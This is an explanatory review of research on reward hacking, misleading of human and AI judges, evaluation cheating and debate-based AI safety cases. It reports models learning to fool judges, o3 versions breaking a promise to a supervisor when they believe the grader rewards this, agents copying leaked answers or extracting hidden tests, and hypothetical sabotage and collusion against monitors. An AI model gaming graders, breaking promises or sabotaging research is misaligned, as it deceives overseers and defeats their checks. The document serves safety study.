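In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same kind of over-optimisation misleads human judges. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human verdicts, to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

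| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Change in approval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

The models' answers were hardly more often correct than before, so most of the rise in approval did not reflect better answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. Less effort from the judges doesn't explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

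Suppose a developer had measured the 46.7% before training and used it to correct the results from after training. Even with no false alarms, the corrected error rate would be only 56% of the true rate.

The trained model's wrong answers were more consistent, and it was better at making up evidence that people found convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed all the students' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed at least one of the students'.

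The models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the judges had little time. The programming reward was also deliberately crude, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than RL itself, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

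### Models that side with the grader

A system could exploit a judge's mistakes without representing the judge, as in the hidden-errors example. But recent models sometimes reason explicitly about what a grader will reward. It is hard to measure whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or help its users, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users want.

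Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. Working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, they wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other set reverses this. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the copies' code. If both copies follow the grader, the researchers call the model reward-seeking. Telling the model what the grader rewards would be less reliable, since it might recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

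They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less between versions. This suggests that the later versions weren't simply becoming more suggestible.

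The most worrying result came from a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. One set of documents had taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set had taught it the reverse. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

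An evaluator who tested the late version only where it expected a reward for honesty would see it break 9% of its promises. Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. When choosing between two ways of writing a loop, one model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

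The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party on all four kinds of task for two of the models, but on only one kind for the model trained to please users. They attribute the weaker result mostly to how they trained that model. The released o3 also had safety training, so its rate of broken promises may differ from 87%.

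### Why the habit spreads

Working out what the grader wants can earn reward on almost any task, unlike a trick that fools only one test. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse RL therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL, and tests it on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Developers who add more kinds of task to make a model more capable may therefore also make it more likely to try to satisfy the grader.

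It may be possible to forecast which habits will grow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how a behaviour will change during RL, based on how common it is beforehand and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Across 318 runs, a related formula's predictions of the improvement in each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual improvements. In the example of the hidden errors, a starting share of 1% and a small advantage in acceptance were enough to ruin the system eventually. But the developer could make that forecast only if they knew about the hidden errors, which the judge can't reveal.

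### Cheating in evaluations

Agents sometimes satisfy a judge by breaking the rules of a task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, reports cheating by released models in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Such cheating can make a model appear to have a skill it lacks.

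*Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, published by The Decoder, reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions. Højmark and colleagues cite another case from the independent evaluator METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would mark its work. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

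Any method of detecting cheating is also a judge that can make mistakes. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to search records of agents' past runs for cheating and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. The human check guards against false alarms, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed other cases.

### An optimiser that deleted correct rules

A system can learn to satisfy the judge even when no model is being trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automatic optimisers that repeatedly rewrote AI agents' instructions and kept the versions that scored best. Most of the agents reviewed contracts.

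In one case, a data-processing bug had labelled some faulty clauses as compliant, although human reviewers had written that they broke the rules. When the agent correctly pointed out that one agreement lacked legally required tax clauses, the judge followed the label and counted a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the rules about tax from the agent's instructions. This made the agent worse at its job, even though its scores improved. In an ordinary evaluation, the bad label would only have made one score slightly wrong.

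The optimiser also found weaknesses without being directed to them. One judge compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

Wahi caught a more blatant failure by accident. One test of 47 contract cases contained an item that no honest agent could pass, because its answer key counted a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. Some agents still scored 47 out of 47 because they had found saved copies of the expected answers and repeated them. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%.

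Wahi now plants such items so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method takes little effort and can reveal unforeseen leaks of the answers. It would not have caught the stock passage, which raised the score without making it perfect. An agent could also avoid an investigation by cheating on only some items, or by recognising the impossible one and failing it deliberately. Wahi hasn't seen either happen, but the evidence comes from one company's systems, all built on one family of models.

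### Withholding a judge from training

A developer can train with one judge and measure the error rate with another, but this helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. In the retry example, suppose the second judge has the same 5% miss and false-alarm rates as the first. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would reject about 80% of the submitted answers, alerting the developer to the problem. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would reject none.

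In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models were never trained on the verdicts of the people who judged their outputs. Those people still missed far more errors after the training, presumably because the rewards imitated how people judge and so shared their weaknesses. A second AI judge is no safer if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and the evidence on juries of AI judges suggests that it often will.

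Testing on withheld cases may not reveal whether a system has learned to please the judge if the same judge marks those cases too. In Wahi's largest test, the optimiser saw 81 cases but not the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases it saw and 10.5 on the rest, which is good evidence that the optimiser hadn't just memorised cases. But the same judge marked both groups, so if the agent had learned to please that judge with keywords, its score would presumably have risen on both.

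A withheld judge also loses its independence if the developer keeps consulting it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system, and the judge would find errors in 5% of each version's outputs over the long run. If the developer tests each version on 400 outputs and releases the best, the winner's measured error rate will typically be about 3% by chance alone. If the versions really do differ, the developer will also tend to pick the one that best exploits the withheld judge's mistakes. A final judge that nobody consults until the choice is made avoids both problems, but it can be used this way only once.

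### Auditing accepted outputs and re-measuring the miss rate

Experts can also check a random sample of the outputs the judge accepts, taken from the version the developer plans to release. In the retry example, about 17 of the first 20 answers they checked would be wrong. In the hidden-errors example, after 20 rounds, 100 accepted outputs would contain about five errors.

The audit works only if the experts can see errors that the judge can't. If they check 300 accepted outputs and find nothing wrong, the rule of three puts the error rate among accepted outputs below 1%. If they miss 60% of the errors, that limit rises to 2.5%. Training may have raised the experts' miss rate along with the judge's, and Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who spot-checks a few outputs may be fooled just as their judges were. More time should help. For the reading questions, the judges who were often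 fooled had three minutes, while the people who supplied the right answers had no time limit. The study didn't test how much better the judges would have done with an hour.

Re-measuring m after each round of training shows whether the system has begun to exploit the judge. In the example of the hidden errors, m rises from 7% to 37% in the first round. Given 50 wrong outputs from each version, the judge would miss about 4 before training and 19 after it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. As the system improves, though, the experts have to check more outputs to find 50 wrong ones. They end up checking so many that they measure the error rate directly and no longer need m.

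The new figure also goes out of date quickly. In the same example, one more round of training raises m from 37% to 92%. If the developer rewards the system for avoiding the errors that the experts found, the experts become part of the judge, and further training will favour the errors they miss.

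## What if no one can check the answers, and a safety case rests on human judgement?

Expert audits, calibration sets and fresh estimates of the miss rate all require someone who can eventually tell whether an answer is right. If AI systems do research that people cannot fully check, there may be no such person. Oversight of AI "bottoms out in human judgement", according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), and the people who make those judgements are becoming the weakest part of that oversight as AI outputs grow longer and more complex.

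In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to call such a system safe anyway. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

### From a debate to an error rate

They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, slightly better than people could. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, doing what would take one or two weeks of human labour, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

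To prevent this, the developers train the agent through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One copy of the agent defends an answer and another attacks it. An AI model that simulates a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. If false claims are harder to defend than to refute, training should favour honest answers. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the ε in their safety case is a true error rate. They make four claims:

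1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could win more often by changing its approach.
2. Debaters near that equilibrium give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

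Nobody can yet provide good evidence for the claim about equilibrium. A model might engage in what researchers call exploration hacking, where it avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Even perfect training would only make a model good at winning debates, so the rest of the argument depends on whether winning requires being right.

### An ideal computation in place of an answer key

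Nobody has the correct answers, so the developers can't test whether good debaters are usually right by marking what they say. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a hypothetical computation, M, that would take far too much computing power to run. M generates every possible argument and counterargument and follows each line of reasoning to its end, where the simulated human judge decides the result. If each claim rested on ten subclaims and the tree of arguments were five levels deep, the judge would have to decide 100,000 end points.

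A debate follows only one path through that tree. Strong debaters can foresee how each path would go, so the outcome of one path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who is better. M is a version of the ideal judge and replaces the answer key. The developer has to show that trained debaters give nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

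Debate could fail to match M because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with realistic computing power. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion by breaking it into 100 subclaims. One is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can work out which. In an ordinary debate Bob has to choose one subclaim to attack, and he will nearly always choose a true one and lose. M would examine all 100 and find the flaw.

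*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's job to assigning a probability to each subclaim. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say 99% for every subclaim. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37%, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion. She can't gain anything by challenging his probabilities either, because on average they are exactly right.

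The weakness of this method is that small changes in Bob's probabilities can change the result. If he gave each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true instead of 99%, the chance that all of them are true would rise from 37% to about 90%. The method therefore needs "stability", meaning that such changes don't alter the final answer. Buhl and colleagues explain that the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

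Even a proof that debate reproduces M wouldn't show that M is right. Some true judgements may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work. A false conclusion could also rest on steps that each look sound. For example, Alice might use "robust" to mean "survives ten known attacks" in one branch and "survives any attack" in another. A judge who sees only one end point could answer every question correctly without noticing the change in meaning. Some debate protocols let Bob expose such inconsistencies by cross-examining Alice, but prover-estimator debate does not.

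### How wrong can the human judge be?

M can only be as good as the verdicts at its end points. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry about systematic errors, such as believing claims that play on a common bias. They need an upper limit on how often people are systematically wrong about reality, and another on how often the simulated judge systematically departs from what people would say. If people are wrong on at most 2% of questions and the simulation departs from them on at most 1%, the simulation is wrong on at most 3%.

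They think the main threat to the simulation is that the AI judge will deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They would use tests to show that the judge isn't capable of such deception, but they doubt this will work for sufficiently capable judges. Training can also over-optimise against the simulation, as it can against any judge whose verdicts decide the reward.

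To show that people are accurate enough, the developer could hold trial debates in fields such as mathematics and compare their verdicts with known answers. Buhl and colleagues list three defeaters, or reasons to doubt this evidence.

Nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. Finding that level is harder than choosing a target for ε, because a mistake at one end point can affect the rest of the argument. If an argument needs 20 independent subclaims and people misjudge 1% of them, about 18% of such arguments contain a misjudged subclaim. A dishonest debater can raise that share by looking for subclaims that people get wrong. Until someone works out how errors at the end points affect M's final answer, even a precise measurement of human accuracy won't show whether the judge is good enough.

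Results from fields with known answers may not carry over to fields without them. People who reliably spot a bad step in a proof may still be too easily persuaded that an experiment on a small model is evidence about a larger one. Where answers can't be verified, Buhl and colleagues suggest at least checking whether human judgement looks reasonable and whether it is affected by known biases. They list the possibility of undiscovered human biases as the remaining defeater.

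Buhl and colleagues reply that moral and emotional biases are probably less common in AI research than elsewhere, though they still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. They also hope to improve the verdicts by giving judges better tools and finding the right number and type of judges. This is more a research plan than an answer to the defeaters. The researchers who compared AI safety proposals for *TASTE* were working in this field, yet their preferences on arbitrary pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the case, and they don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

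*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with three of the same authors, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI-generated safety research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Most 19th-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and new theory forced them to give it up. Physicists could wait for that correction, but a developer who is wrong about a dangerous AI system may deploy it before discovering the mistake.

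Bowkis and colleagues also point out that an assessment can go wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose it relies on three studies, each with a 10% chance of missing a serious problem. If the studies are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all three would miss the problem if it were. Then the chance is at least 5%. A judge who correctly approved each study could still approve a conclusion that understates the risk by a factor of 50. They say debate may not help, because existing protocols have no good way of combining correlated evidence.

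### How many errors can the setting tolerate?

Even if the developer could establish a limit on ε, that limit would not be zero. Since Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judge fails or how much harm each failure would do, they make the worst-case assumption that every remaining error is a deliberate harmful action by a highly competent saboteur. They then argue that effective sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to get that many past the judge in one run.

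Suppose a run consists of n = 1,000 actions and sabotage takes Z = 5 bad ones (both numbers are invented). If each action is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least five bad actions is

$$P=1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{1000}{k}\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{1000-k}$$

| True error rate | Expected bad actions per run | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4% |
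| 0.2% | 2 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 56% |
| 1% | 10 | 97% |

When the error rate rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of sabotage rises about 150-fold. A mistake about the judge could easily account for that difference. If a developer measures an error rate of 0.1% with a judge that misses 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.5%. A developer who is 90% sure that the true error rate is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5%, should put the chance of sabotage at 5.9%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the developer trusted the judge too much.

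The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but a competent saboteur is unlikely to spread them that way. Suppose the agent's actions are flawless in nine runs out of ten, but the tenth run concerns a topic on which 1% of its actions are bad and the judge can't tell. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of sabotage in a randomly chosen run rises from 0.4% to 9.7%.

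Without any assumption about how errors cluster, the most that follows from the error rate is

$$P(\text{at least } Z \text{ bad actions})\le\frac{n\varepsilon}{Z}$$

At ε = 0.1%, a run contains one bad action on average. If more than a fifth of runs contained five or more, the average would be higher than one, so the chance of five or more in a run is at most 20%. An agent that saved up its errors and committed them in groups of five would reach that limit. At ε = 0.5% the limit is 100%, so the error rate gives no protection. To guarantee the original 0.4% without assuming independence, the developer would have to show that ε is at most 0.002%, or one bad action in 50,000.

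Runs must also be independent. Buhl and colleagues have the developers reset the agent and datacentre each time so that the agent can't spread its sabotage over several runs, but they note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of one model might also coordinate without communicating, because they would reason alike. With ε = 0.1%, if bad actions accumulated across runs, the chance of sabotage would reach 56% after five runs and 97% after ten. Even if every run is isolated and independent, the chance that at least one of 100 runs contains five or more bad actions is about 31%.

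As a safeguard, the developers would hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passes them all. Like repeated votes from one judge, the extra debates add little protection if the judge can't recognise the flaw. The paper might also mislead without stating anything false, and Buhl and colleagues admit that debate may not catch this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that debaters who stay honest and on task could still pursue hidden objectives through what they disclose in the transcript.

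### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other improvements, letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. A precise version of this idea assumes that people are wrong on at most a share η of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a share η of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

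If the assumption is true, Bob can overrule every answer that people get wrong. He can also abuse this power by overruling correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that holds whichever answers he overrules within his limit. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and η is 1%, which lets Bob overrule ten answers. He can break a single chain of reasoning by overruling one answer, but if Alice has 11 arguments that share no questions, and each is enough on its own, he can't break them all. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when an argument that robust exists. It is unclear how far this holds for realistic debaters.

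A rule covering every possible question would be too large to write down. A frozen copy of Bob could serve as the rule, considering each question separately with no memory of the others. The developers could then check a sample of questions to see whether the copy overrules too many. However, Bob would have to work out a great deal before he knew which questions the debate would reach.

The share η also depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters trained to win will steer towards questions that suit them, which may be very unusual. If half of the questions that debates ended on came from the 1% that people get wrong, people would be wrong on about half of what they judged. A good record on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make debate safe. Developers can see which questions trained debaters produce by running the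 debates. But they may not know the ordinary distribution of questions, so they may be unable to check that Bob stayed within a limit defined by it.

A limit defined over a broad range of questions can also make Bob too powerful. The questions relevant to one experiment might make up less than 1% of the total. If Bob chose his rule after learning the topic, he could overrule all of them, and Alice would lose no matter how good her evidence was.

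A more basic objection is that nobody can measure η on questions that have no known answers. One reply is that developers can sometimes get better answers, for example by giving a team of specialists several weeks, and then see how often the ordinary judges differ from the team. That would reveal mistakes due to haste or ignorance, but not the ones that the specialists share. Another reply is that developers can raise η until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. This makes the protocol as cautious as it can be while remaining useful, but it only shows how much human error the protocol can tolerate, not how much there is. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and debate stops being useful at η = 2%, the developer won't learn from this procedure that the system is unsafe.

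### Experiments on judges of debates

Researchers can measure how well people judge debates if they choose questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as "mirror life". About half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged the same question before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

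The gain from debate is encouraging, but part of it could have come from people abandoning a wrong belief and then guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. With only about 90 people in the group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues pooled this group with people who read a debate before discussing it with others, accuracy after reading was 61.3%, which is clearly better. Their results also bear on the hope of finding the right number and type of judges. Combining judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%, while discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

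Debaters can also sway people with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or excessive length. These techniques shifted the verdicts of 369 participants towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used the technique.

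The shift may be larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model. But they used fixed techniques, and a debater trained against human judges might find better ones. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain that difference, because each story had a fixed order. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been harder to solve.

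Judges can choose the wrong answer even when a debater points out the flaw in the argument for it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest AI judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) instead attributes most of human judges' wrong verdicts to poor performance by the debater with the correct answer, usually a bad choice of quotations. More training might fix this, but it would also make the dishonest debater more skilful. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes relying less on the judge's scrutiny by having the AI systems cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge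 can verify.

The safety case needs a simulated judge as well as a human one, and results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In three of them, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge missed by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject many more correct ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only a narrow prerequisite of the debate safety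 case.

Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

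This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a judge during training, but the result depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could see the exploitation only because they had the true answers, which developers won't have for the research that the safety case is about.

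All of these judges have error rates far above 0.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, because the participants judged whole debates, while M concerns only the small questions at the end points, which may be much easier. Researchers could test that directly in mathematics or programming, but the result would still have to carry over to fields without an answer key. These experiments depend heavily on an answer key. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, the judges had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct.

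### Hazards, owners and residual risk

Safety engineers would assess what the developer did about the judge's weaknesses while building the system, as well as the final argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model behaves badly in tests. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case that merely approves a finished product risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

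This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because the sketch relies heavily on how developers train the system and has them continue training it during use. But it treats human error mainly as a gap in an argument. A safety engineer would treat it as a hazard and first try to eliminate it, for example by restricting the agent to work that people or programs can check. If that made the agent useless, the engineer would then try to reduce the risk with better tools for judges or fewer permissions for the agent. Some risk would remain, and a named "risk owner" would have to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Buhl and colleagues don't say who that would be.

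### Recording and closing the defeater

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording such doubts, based on 46 papers and their own experience with safety cases. The form asks what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it applies, and how the developer will respond. It also gives the defeater a status: open, mitigated or residual. They found that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives nobody anything to investigate. "The judge may be wrong" has the same fault. A usable card has to describe a particular way of being wrong, as in this invented example for the debate safety case:

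| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Judges accept "this monitor catches 99% of sabotage" when the monitor's training data included the test cases |
| Why | It would refute the claim that human input has bounded systematic error; severity is high because later safety decisions rely on the monitor |
| Who | Two machine-learning engineers and an outside statistician; nobody with experience of data leaks |
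| When | Whenever a debate turns on a test result; review after each round of training |
| Where | Human verdicts at the end points, and the AI model that simulates them |
| How | Plant leaks in old experiments and count how many the judges miss; give judges a tool that compares the two data sets |
| Residual risk | The tool misses test cases that someone has reworded |
| Status | Open |

The developer shouldn't change the status to "mitigated" just because the judges now have a tool. Gohar and colleagues also ask for evidence that a mitigation works and for its limitations. The developer could test the judges on questions from real debates, and decide in advance that they must catch at least 95% of planted leaks. Success would still leave some doubt, because the agent's own leaks may be harder to spot than planted ones. If the judges failed and nobody had a better mitigation, the status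 should be "residual", and the risk owner would have to decide whether to let the agent do this kind of work at all.

One of their cards shows how an apparent safeguard can hide a shared weakness. A drone's safety case relied on combining radar, optical sensors and radio signals from other aircraft, on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card proposes a fix for the optical sensor but notes that it isn't available on all aircraft and that the drone could still miss other aircraft. The card leaves the defeater open. A developer who answers doubts about one judge by adding two more should record the assumption that the judges' errors are independent.

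A case could collect hundreds of cards. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they would reduce confidence in the main claim, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely they are to hold up and how much work they would take to resolve. Systematic human error would rank near the top on the first three criteria, but it may also take the most work, so a team under pressure might start elsewhere. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records and resolves many minor doubts to make the case look thorough while leaving out the serious ones. Their suggested remedies include third-party assessment and formal criteria for completeness. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.
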